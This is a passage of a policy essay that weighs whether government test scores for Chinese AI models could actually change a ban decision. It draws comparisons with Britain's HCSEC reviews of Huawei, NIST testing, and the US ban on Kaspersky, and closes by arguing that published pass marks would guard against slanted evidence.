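A sponsor's motive doesn't determine the result. Britain set up HCSEC hoping to keep Huawei's equipment safe enough to use, but HCSEC reported that it could give only limited assurance. American security agencies sponsored NIST's testing, and Chinese software won. In both cases the testers could reach an answer the sponsor didn't want, and they published it. Team B's members, by contrast, were chosen for the answer they were likely to give.

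It is therefore more useful to ask whether any result could change the decision, and sometimes none could. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. As Just Security explains, the department considered this risk unacceptable however well the product worked. A similar ban on Moonshot would depend on Chinese law and the company's ties to the state. CAISI's scores would be irrelevant, and officials who cited them would make a legal and political judgment look like a test result.

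If a model is restricted because it is easy to hijack, the scores are essential. Such a restriction should apply to any model with the same weakness, including American ones, and end when the developer fixes that weakness. The House chairmen recommend both evaluations and a bar on Chinese models in federal systems, with a narrow process for exceptions. If the bar takes effect regardless of the test results, the evaluations can influence only the exceptions.

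The official in Just Security responds to such doubts by arguing that restrictions without published evidence are worse, because they look arbitrary to businesses and allies and help those who say there is nothing to worry about. Restrictions based on test results would be more credible abroad and more likely to survive in court. Testing is also useful if no ban follows. HCSEC, for example, told phone companies about hundreds of faults to fix or work around.

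This reply is right about honest evidence, but slanted evidence can be worse than none. People can argue openly about a ban based on distrust of Beijing, but selective scores make the same ban look scientific, and most readers can't repeat the tests. The official also wants the government to "degrade" China's AI developers, and someone with that aim would welcome bad scores more than good ones. CAISI could reduce the danger by publishing the pass mark before the test and reporting every model that fails, American or Chinese.
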